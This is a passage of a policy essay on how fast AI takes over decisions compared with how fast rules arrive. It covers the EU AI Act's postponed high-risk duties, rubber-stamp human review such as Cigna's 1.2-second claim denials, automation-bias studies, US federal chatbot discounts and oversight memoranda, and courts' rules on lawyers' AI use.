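The model also quantifies Collingridge's dilemma. On the fast curve, lawmakers who need three years have to start when only about 1% of organizations have delegated the decision. With so few users, they will have little evidence about what goes wrong. Waiting until 25% have delegated it would give them much better evidence, but they would be late even on the slow curve.

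The model does not apply to a rule written before adoption. The logistic curve never reaches zero, so the window grows without limit as the starting share approaches zero, and if lawmakers finish before anyone has delegated the decision, their speed no longer matters. The US Defense Department attempted something like this in 2012 with its directive on autonomous weapons. Lawmakers who act this early run the risk Dickinson describes of guessing wrong.

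Survey figures for American legal occupations give limited support for the three-year rise. The share using generative AI at work went from 17% to 67% in five quarters, and a logistic curve through those two points would go from 10% to 90% in about two and a half years. But the share later fell to 53%, which doesn't fit a logistic curve, and the survey counted any use, such as tidying up a memo, which doesn't involve delegating a decision.

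The weakest part of the model is L, the share at which lock-in sets in. Nobody knows what that share is, or whether a single share marks lock-in at all, and the best evidence comes from earlier systems such as electronic health records. In the table's slow case, lowering L from 50% to 30% removes almost all of the two-year margin.

D also depends on adoption. As more organizations use a technology, more of them will lobby against restrictions, which lengthens D. A scandal can shorten it. Jedlička accuses the pessimists of leaving out this negative feedback, and the model leaves it out too.

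### Europe postpones its rules

The European Union's AI Act, which covers many of the decisions at issue here, is a real case of D getting longer. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and lawmakers then had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations.

The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its duties apply in phases, as the law firm CMS explains. Bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to follow on August 2, 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products. On November 19, 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changing the timetable. The postponement became law on July 27, 2026, six days before the first deadline.

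| High-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring, law enforcement, migration and the courts | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

For stand-alone systems, the time from the first proposal to rules that apply has therefore grown from a little over five years to more than six and a half. The postponed duties include human oversight, so the delay bears directly on who decides. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system can count as high-risk even if a person takes part in the decision. Once the rules apply, a company won't be able to avoid them simply by having a person sign off.

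Defenders of the EU's delay give practical reasons. Lawmakers' official reasoning, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, is that compliance became a heavier burden than expected because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so was the work of setting up national authorities and the system for assessing products. Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice president of the European Commission, denied that the EU was retreating and said the supporting standards and guidelines had to be in place first, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* reports that Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer, called the delay inevitable because companies had practically no chance of meeting the original date.

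These reasons carry some weight, because in August 2026 many of the people and standards needed for enforcement were missing. Keeping the old date might have produced a rule that companies couldn't follow and authorities couldn't check. On this view, the EU was already late and merely acknowledged this by postponing the rule.

But the reasons for a delay don't affect how fast organizations adopt AI in the meantime. In the timing model, adding 16 months to D lowers the margin from +2 years to about +0.7 in the slow case, and from −1.5 to about −2.8 in the fast case. If half of organizations had already delegated a decision when the delay began, the share by the end of the delay would be 64% on the slow curve and 88% on the fast one. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, performance evaluation, promotion and termination among the decisions affected. Employers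 can keep building AI into these decisions before the high-risk duties apply, though they still have to follow other laws.

Some critics think the EU also wasted the time it gained. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's requirements for high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". If she is right, companies will face much the same difficulties in 2027. TRT World mentions media reports of lobbying by large technology firms, so missing standards may not be the only reason for the delay.

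It is hard to say whether the dates will move again. The Commission wanted to link them to the availability of standards, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Fixed dates prevent an open-ended delay, but if the standards are late again, lawmakers will have to either enforce the rules without them or grant a second extension.

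European lawmakers can act quickly when the task is easier. They passed the postponement about eight months after the Commission proposed it, and in the same law they banned AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. The ban applies from December 2, 2026. The harm was concrete and widely condemned, and a ban doesn't need the same standards and assessments. Human oversight of a hiring system or a court's risk score is much harder to specify.

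Each month of delay also exempts more systems. Legal 500 explains that high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Many will probably lose the exemption because companies often update AI software, but it also gives companies some reason to leave old designs unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case, nine years after the Commission's first proposal, but a hiring tool sold to private employers in November 2027 has no final deadline.

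## Can a decision pass to AI while a person still signs it?

Many rules on AI, including the oversight duties that the European Union has postponed, rely on a person to make the final decision. This protects human control only if that person is able and willing to decide differently from the AI. Economists had already studied the same problem between bosses and subordinates.

### Information and time

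*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a boss who has the right to choose a project and a subordinate who recommends one. Each can put effort into finding out which projects are good. An informed boss picks the project she prefers. An uninformed boss accepts the recommendation, because choosing without information would probably be worse. The subordinate then has real authority over the choice, although the boss keeps formal authority.

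How hard she looks depends on what she gains by knowing:

Gain from being informed = (1 − αe) × B

Here B is the value of her preferred project, e is the chance that the subordinate is informed, and α is the share of B she can expect when the subordinate gets his favorite. If α and e are both 0.5, being informed herself is worth 75% of B to her. If both are 0.95, it is worth about 10%. A better subordinate therefore gives her less reason to check, and she may be right not to.

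If software takes the subordinate's place in Aghion and Tirole's model, the doctor or official who signs is the boss. The software has usually processed the whole file, while the person signing has a few minutes and other cases waiting. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency, both present in a busy clinic, among the things that shift real authority to subordinates.

In the model, losing control has a benefit, because a subordinate works harder when he expects his boss to overrule him less often. This benefit doesn't carry over to software, which doesn't put in more effort when a doctor trusts it.

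The model also covers arrangements like Phase Two of Utah's prescription pilot, in which the AI acts and a clinician reviews the result afterwards. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. The boss can still stop a project after it starts, but stopping it causes a loss, so she does so only when letting it continue would be worse. As that loss grows, she tolerates worse decisions. Real authority can therefore keep moving to the software even though the written rule stays the same.

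### How a review becomes a formality

A doctor who spends two hours a day reviewing 40 prescription renewals has three minutes for each. If her clinic buys software that prepares renewals and she soon has 400 a day, the same two hours leave her 18 seconds for each, even though nobody has told her to stop reading the charts.

Suppose the software is right 98% of the time. A reviewer who opens every chart finds nothing to correct in 49 out of 50, and she learns that checking is mostly wasted effort. If she rarely works through a case unaided, she may also lose some of the skill needed to spot the error in the fiftieth.

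Disagreeing can be risky too. If she overrides a good recommendation, she alone is to blame, whereas some of the blame for accepting a bad one falls on the software and the people who bought it. Some employers also penalize staff for departing from the software's estimates. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, used a program called nH Predict to estimate how many days of rehabilitation a patient should need. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, says internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the program's projection, and staff who missed it risked discipline.

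Finally, the clinic may record only that she signed. If its system doesn't store the software's recommendation with her decision, managers can't later tell whether she ever disagreed, and she has no record to support a complaint that the pace is unsafe.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Many American states require a doctor at a health insurer to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

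Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") checks each test or treatment against a list of the conditions that justify it. When the codes don't match, the claim goes to a medical director to sign, and former employees said the directors signed in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica. Directors also received monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

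One director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work, compared with about 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work, at five minutes each. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who led the system's development, said manual review would have meant hiring many more doctors.

Before PxDx, Cigna had often paid small claims without looking at them, because reviewing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars. PxDx therefore often didn't replace a doctor's careful review. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It had until then paid for every such test without review. It estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Those patients' claims went from being paid automatically to being denied automatically under a doctor's signature.

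Cigna called the report biased and incomplete in a public reply. It said PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and issues denials that make up less than 1% of the company's total claims. Cigna also said the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it, and doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. According to the Becker's article *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, the company said a physician individually reviews claims that don't match and receives no more than 50 at a time. Cigna and the former doctor therefore agree on the size of a batch but disagree about what the physician does with it.

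The 94% figure doesn't settle that, because the laws at issue require a doctor for denials, and approvals need no such protection. Appeals are also a weak check. ProPublica found a document in which Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. One patient who appealed, a physician billed $350 for a vitamin D test, won seven months after the test, when an outside reviewer found the test justified.

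Cigna also says that PxDx only matches codes and involves no AI, which seems accurate. But this makes little difference to who decides, because a doctor with 1.2 seconds couldn't check either a lookup table or a language model.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that its process met this requirement. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected a reading of the plans that lets an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also doubted that doctors could oversee the algorithm at all in 1.2 seconds per request.

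That is a strong statement about formal and real authority, but he made it before anyone had proved the facts, when a judge generally has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. On one point where he did look at evidence, he agreed with Cigna that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and denied breaking federal benefits law.

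The case has moved slowly since then. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and two named plaintiffs remained. The court had scheduled the trial for November 30, 2027. On October 30, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million people, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). No court has yet found that Cigna's doctors failed to review claims.

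In the timing model's terms, the rule in this case was on time but enforcement lagged. California law already allowed only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna adopted the system more than a decade before ProPublica's report, and one plaintiff learned of it only from that article.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers usually test for it by giving people advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong.

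In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. Half received sound advice throughout, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%, although all had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. No group worked without AI, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. Still, the training clearly did not fully protect the physicians from bad advice.

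An older experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
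|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got most of the misleading cases wrong. That group had only five members, and nobody's health depended on their answers.

People can also trust machines too little. In a large experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023), radiologists reading chest X-rays gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment. We therefore can't assume that automation bias is the same in every clinic. It probably depends on workload, how the software presents its advice, and how often that advice has been right.

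### Does requiring a human reviewer help?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the technology policy scholar Ben Green, examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong and correcting its biases. He also argues that requiring oversight makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. An agency can defend buying it by saying that an official makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that official.

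Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. These checks would come when they are most useful, before anyone depends on the system. They would also be slow and expensive, and agencies would be tempted to test oversight on unusually attentive staff.

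His argument is strongest against rules that require a reviewer without setting conditions for the review. It is weaker as a claim about people's ability to catch a tool's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused a risk-scoring tool to show some wrong scores. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with other information, including what the caller had told them.

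Software design also affects how readily people accept an AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that make people think before accepting advice, for instance by asking for their own answer first. In their experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. A hospital that chooses software by staff satisfaction might well reject the version that best prevents staff from relying too much on the AI.

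### Chatbots that nobody approved

In the cases so far, an institution has at least chosen the system and assigned somebody to review it. A professional who opens a chatbot in a browser skips both steps, along with the procurement and approval rules that slow the adoption of official tools. A caseworker can paste in the facts of a claim, ask whether to grant it, and type the answer into the official form as her own.

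She is still liable, but liability works only when somebody discovers an error and traces it. If the chatbot's answer is merely worse than her own would have been, nobody may find out that the chatbot played a part.

Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and KPMG. Among employees who used AI at work, 57% said they had hidden their use of it or presented its work as their own, and 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. In a 2025 survey for Microsoft, 71% of British employees said they had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, and 51% said they did so every week. Microsoft sells AI tools to employers, so it has an interest in that result.

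These figures cover many kinds of jobs, and most of the use is probably harmless, such as rewording an email. They don't measure how many decisions chatbots have influenced, but they suggest that an institution's purchasing records are a poor guide to how much AI its staff use. Banning the tools may only encourage staff to hide their use, which would leave the institution knowing even less about it.

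### How to tell who decides

The most common measure of real authority is the override rate, the share of recommendations that the reviewer rejects. It is easy to collect and easy to misread. Suppose software is right in 95% of cases, each case has a right and a wrong answer, and overriding a recommendation always switches to the other answer. Three reviewers might then produce these results:

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs overridden | Override rate | Final errors |
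|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Catches nearly every error | 95% | 0% | 4.75% | 0.25% |
| Overrides the wrong cases | 0% | 5% | 4.75% | 9.75% |

The last two have the same override rate, but one removes almost all the errors and the other nearly doubles them. The 91% agreement in Utah's Doctronic pilot is hard to interpret for the same reason. An override rate close to zero over thousands of cases is still a warning sign unless the software is almost perfect.

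The time a reviewer spends on each case is more useful for ruling out real authority than for proving it. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, but a reviewer who keeps a file open for five minutes may not be reading it. How much time a review needs also depends on the decision. If the only question is whether two codes match, a longer look adds little, and it may be more honest to let the software decide openly and give patients an easy way to appeal.

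The most informative measure is what happens when the AI is wrong, and appeals give some evidence of this. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that private Medicare plans denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, with or without AI. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so about a tenth of all denials were overturned. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 80% can't be applied to everyone else, and nobody knows how many of the remaining denials were mistaken.

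A direct test avoids that problem. Airport security systems insert images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. A hospital or benefits agency could add a few deliberately wrong recommendations, count how many its reviewers catch, and stop the rest before they affect anyone. It would need to do this under the normal workload, since a reviewer who catches every error when work is slow may miss most of them with 400 cases waiting. An institution can't run this test on a chatbot it doesn't know its staff are using.

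## How fast are mandates and discounts moving AI into government?

The US federal government has been buying chatbots for its staff since August 2025, often for a dollar or less per agency, and has ordered agencies to adopt AI faster. It has also told them to test and monitor AI that affects people's rights or safety. Access spread within about a year, but many agencies were late to show that they had these safeguards in place.

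### How OneGov gets around the usual delays

Security approvals and early budgeting slow purchases at civilian agencies much as they do at the Pentagon. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which draws partly on interviews with current and former federal employees, explains that the approvals suit AI poorly because they are built for software that rarely changes. FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services, reviews a large package of evidence at the start. After an agency authorizes a product, a major change typically triggers a new assessment. Budgeting begins a year and a half before the fiscal year, so officials must guess what AI tools will cost.

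For decades, agencies also negotiated separate contracts for the same software, often at different prices, according to FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*. Guidance written for AI can add to the delay. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors may struggle to tell when in a purchase they should assess the risks.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's shared buying, launched OneGov in April 2025. Under OneGov, GSA acts as a single buyer, agreeing a price and standard terms with a technology company, and agencies then order from an existing catalog of contracts. On August 6, 2025, GSA (2025) announced that any federal agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 for a year. The government's earlier price was $191 per user, a GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners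 with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. At that price, a year's access for an agency with 1,000 users would have cost $191,000.

At that price an agency hardly needs a budget request, and GSA has already negotiated the deal. The agency still has to authorize the software's security, so OneGov removes only part of the delay, though that part can be large. GSA says that under a related deal, the Transportation Department moved its first users to Google's office software in about 22 days.

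OneGov may also change what agencies ask for. Brian Peltier, the Social Security Administration's chief AI officer, said officials would have to consider "not just what do we want, but what's out there on that marketplace". Mike Horton, who was acting chief AI officer at the Transportation Department, told FedScoop that this was backwards, because agencies need different things from the same product. He also worried that an agency would lose leverage over a vendor if GSA's contracting officers stood between them. GSA replied that agencies still deal directly with the companies and remain responsible for how they use the tools. If so, a OneGov contract can set the price and security terms, but each agency still has to work out which decisions its staff may hand to a chatbot.

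### What happened when the first year ended

OpenAI replaced its $1 offer with a 27-month agreement that began on October 1, 2026. Agencies now pay for each token (a small piece of text that the model reads or writes) at half the usual price, with no minimum order, according to GSA. OpenAI is also waiving a monthly fee of $15 per user, as FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reports. Anthropic followed with a 40% discount on October 27, MeriTalk reported.

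Google has so far kept its introductory price. It first moved the offer's end date from September 30 to November 15, according to FedScoop's *Google extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. The offer then expired, but two days later GSA's website showed a second extension, according to FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. Google wouldn't comment on either extension.

| Product | Introductory price | End of that price | What followed |
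|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | September 30, 2026 | 50% off usage until December 31, 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per user | October 31, 2026, after an extension | 40% off usage, with no announced end date |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | November 15, 2026, after an extension | Same price until February 28, 2027 |

The half-price discount applies to OpenAI's usual rates, not to the old $1 price. As a hypothetical example, if each of an agency's 1,000 employees used $5 worth of ChatGPT a month at the usual rates, the agency would pay $30,000 a year at half price. That is 30,000 times its previous bill, but less than a sixth of what it would have paid before OneGov.

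Usage pricing also restores some of the friction that the $1 offers removed. The analyst firm Gartner warns that agencies will struggle to predict these bills because vendors don't clearly explain how they count and charge for tokens, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. An agency that must budget 18 months ahead might ration access as a result.

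### How many employees use the tools?

GSA says its AI agreements have expanded access to roughly 3.5 million federal employees. This figure includes everyone who could use a tool, whether or not they have. The government's civilian workforce outside the Postal Service is only about 2 million, so the figure presumably includes military personnel or counts some people more than once.

The best figure for actual use comes from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. According to MeriTalk, the agency's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said tracking data show more than 70% of its staff actively using at least one approved tool. The agency had bought six chatbots for every employee and encouraged people to try them, so it probably isn't typical. Starr didn't say how often someone must use a tool to count as active.

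The companies' own figures are harder to interpret. An OpenAI spokesperson said in August 2026 that the company had over 1 million users across federal, state and local government, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. In September OpenAI said that over 1 million government employees had *access*, which is a weaker claim. Anthropic reported that weekly users of its government product had grown about eightfold since February, but such fast growth is much easier from a small base.

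Like the surveys of AI use at work, none of these numbers measures delegation.

### Do introductory prices create dependence?

Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said in August 2026 that prices would "eventually increase". FedScoop reported that by October agencies were contending with "dependency on promotional pricing". The Transportation Department has signed a five-year, $89 million contract for Google's office software, and about 50,000 more workers are due to move to it. Executives at Google and its reseller Carahsoft said the savings from a OneGov deal made that contract possible. A discount can therefore lead to a commitment that outlasts it, although five years is an ordinary length for such a contract.

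Starr has tried to avoid depending on one company. He told MeriTalk that he wants to keep several tools available so that staff can switch as the models improve and so that vendors have to compete for the agency's business. This resembles Collingridge's advice to keep several technologies available.

Federal rules on buying AI have the same aim. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) is a 2025 memorandum by Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies. It directs agencies to make sure they can move their data and to arrange licenses so that no vendor can lock them in. Contracts must also bar vendors from training commercial models on an agency's nonpublic data unless the agency agrees.

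But M-25-22 covers only contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and renewals from then on. OpenAI made its first $1 offer almost two months before that date. The memorandum also exempts common commercial products that merely contain some AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that GSA issued its own contract clause for AI around the start of October 2026, nearly 14 months after the first $1 deal, and that some of those who had commented on the clause were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice.

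Having several vendors protects an agency's budget better than it protects human control. If one company doubles its prices, staff can switch to another company's chatbot. But switching won't restore human control if the agency no longer employs people who can do the work without a chatbot.

### One memorandum to speed AI up and restrain it

On the same day, Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, told agencies to "remove unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" that hold AI back. This memorandum, M-25-21, also contains the main safeguards for civilian agencies, so the same office is both removing obstacles to AI use and writing the rules for it, as with Utah's prescription pilots.

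The safeguards apply to high-impact AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. A use can qualify even when a person oversees the decision. M-25-21 lists purposes that agencies should presume are high-impact if the AI plays that role, including deciding who can receive benefits, assessing the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, and hiring or firing federal staff. For every high-impact use, an agency must:

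- test the AI before deployment
- write an impact assessment, which somebody outside the development team reviews and an accountable official signs
- monitor the AI for errors and harm
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight
- offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document these practices, and they must safely stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply. But pilots of limited size and duration are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and that officer can also waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations. The requirements don't cover intelligence agencies or national security systems.

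Enforcement depends mainly on the agencies, whose own officials decide whether a use is high-impact, review the assessment and accept the risk. OMB can ask to see their reasons, but M-25-21 gives the public no rights, so someone who loses a benefit because of untested AI would have to challenge the decision under other laws.

### What the inventories show

Civilian agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year. Brookings found in these lists that 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses in 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. Five agencies accounted for just over half of the 2025 uses. Many uses were for office work, but others were closer to decisions about people. The Justice Department listed 170 uses that support law enforcement, and the Department of Veterans Affairs listed 166 in health and medical services.

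These figures probably exaggerate the speed of adoption, because OMB clarified its reporting instructions in 2024 and 2025. Offices differed on whether to list ordinary statistical software as AI. The inventories leave out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and anything deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting effort that began in 2025. They count uses rather than decisions, so a system that screens a million applications counts once.

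Nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were still pilots or hadn't yet been deployed. This helps anyone who wants rules to come first, since an agency can cancel a pilot with little loss. But the pilot exemption in M-25-21 means an agency may also be testing AI on real cases before it has all the safeguards in place.

Under President Biden, the government required the strictest safeguards for AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome. The Trump administration changed that test to whether the AI is the "principal basis" for the outcome.

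| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported uses | 2,133 | Over 3,600 |
| Test for strict safeguards | Controls or significantly influences outcomes | Principal basis for outcomes |
| Uses that met the test | 351 (16.5%) | 445 (12.3%) |

If the 2024 share had held, about 600 uses would have carried the high-impact label in 2025. The new test can't explain the whole difference, because the mix of uses changed too, so Brookings compared more than 1,000 uses that appeared under the same name in both years. Of those that had needed strict safeguards in 2024, 175 kept the equivalent label and 32 lost it. Eight other uses gained it. The 32 that lost it included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, some of which help FBI field offices prioritize threats. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision.

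Thirty-two is a small number, but the reason agencies gave is worrying because an official who accepts nearly every recommendation can still say that her own judgment was the principal basis for each decision. The older test would cover this case more easily, since the AI plainly influences her decisions. Agencies also apply the new test inconsistently. Two Justice Department offices listed what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, and only one called it high-impact.

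A Dutch scandal suggests how much can depend on this distinction. The country's tax authority used a risk-scoring model to help choose which childcare-benefit claims officials should check, and the authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The scandal caused serious financial and psychological hardship and, as Brookings notes, contributed to the fall of the government. Because people examined the claims the model selected, an agency under the current American test could argue that the score wasn't the principal basis for their decisions. It would be much harder to argue that the score had no significant influence.

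The Brookings study found that agencies' inventories lacked some of the required information about safeguards for over 85% of deployed high-impact uses. However, agencies compiled the inventories before the April 2026 deadline, and Brookings counted a safeguard as missing if the agency described it as "in process". Agencies may also have tested systems whose entries were blank, but the public couldn't check.

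### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies responded to the deadline in very different ways, according to *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, for which FedScoop contacted 28 of them. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the missing information for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrew four others from deployment. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued any use that didn't comply. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, although its inventory showed that an independent review was unfinished.

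The Energy Department instead relabeled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact, which exempted them. That label may well be correct for a general office tool. The departments of Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security were among those that had posted no update.

Homeland Security published its update in July, about three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the department had more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages. Customs and Border Protection, one of its agencies, downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers without explaining why and deleted the safeguard information it had already published. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, asked what had happened between April and July with tools that should have had safeguards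 or been switched off.

As in the Cigna case, the rule came early and enforcement lagged, so slow lawmaking can't explain these delays. M-25-21 was in place four months before the first $1 chatbot offer, and Anex-Ries points out that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024. The withdrawals at Veterans Affairs and Labor are encouraging, though, because they show that agencies could still remove AI when a rule required it.

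That may become harder as the tools do more of the work. On October 20, 2026, Google launched a government version of Gemini that can evaluate contract bids and process pay stubs and leases that citizens submit, according to MeriTalk's *Google Launches Gemini for Government Services, With HHS Among Early Users* (2026). A Google executive said short-staffed agencies were especially interested in automating routine paperwork, but that the aim wasn't to replace employees. GSA head Ed Forst described his first year as a time to "get people comfortable" with new tools and wants people to "take big steps" in the next, according to FedScoop's *Google launches Gemini for government services as new ‘agentic solution’*.

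Staff cuts could weaken the oversight that M-25-21 requires. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said cuts had made it untenable to keep a human in the loop. An agency in that position might struggle to review what its AI does or to obey an order to switch it off.

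## How quickly did courts and bar associations make rules?

Federal agencies had rules for high-impact AI before they got chatbots for $1, but courts had no rules on lawyers' use of chatbots when OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. A federal judge in Texas issued one six months later.

The judge, Brantley Starr, required lawyers in his court from May 30, 2023 to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output against law reports or a traditional legal database. About three weeks later, in Mata v. Avianca, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 because their brief cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, the New York judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they made false and misleading statements to the court.

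Bar associations, which license lawyers or represent them, then published guidance. The State Bar of California published its guidance in November 2023. The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules most states adapt, issued Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. The opinion says managing lawyers must set clear policies on generative AI, but how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task.

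| Date | Step | Months after ChatGPT | Whose conduct it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 30, 2023 | Judge Starr requires a certificate | 6 | Lawyers in his court |
| June 22, 2023 | Judge fines lawyers in Mata v. Avianca | 7 | Lawyers in one case |
| November 16, 2023 | State Bar of California publishes guidance | 12 | California lawyers |
| December 12, 2023 | Judiciary of England and Wales publishes guidance | 12 | Judges and their staff |
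| June 2024 | Fifth Circuit decides against an AI rule | 18 | People who file in that court |
| July 29, 2024 | ABA issues Formal Opinion 512 | 20 | Lawyers |
| July 31, 2025 | Federal courts circulate interim guidance | 32 | Federal judges and staff |
| September 1, 2025 | California's court rule takes effect | 33 | Court staff, and judges when they aren't deciding cases |
| January 1, 2027 | Tenth Circuit's checking rule takes effect | 49 | People who file in that court |
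| Mid-2029 or later | Federal Rule of Evidence 707 could take effect | Over 77 | Parties who offer AI evidence at trial |

### Why the first rules came so fast

Courts and bar associations moved quickly mostly because they could rely on existing rules. Lawyers already had to represent clients competently, be honest with the court and supervise the people who help them. In federal court, a lawyer who signs a filing also certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that its legal arguments have a proper basis. None of these duties depends on how the lawyer produced the text, so they applied to lawyers' use of chatbots from the start.

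Judge Margo Brodie applied Rule 11 in October 2026 in Mercante v. Tarzia, a defamation case in Brooklyn. The defendant's lawyer admitted that he had used AI to find cases and cited them without checking, and one of them didn't exist. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) explains that Brodie found a violation because Rule 11 requires lawyers to read the authorities they rely on. Since the rule already existed, the timing model counts zero years for making it.

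A court can also act without waiting for a legislature or for other courts. In one short order, the Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel warned that it would strike filings that were inaccurate because of apparent AI use and give the party 14 days to correct them. But a lawyer who works in several courts has to keep track of each one's orders.

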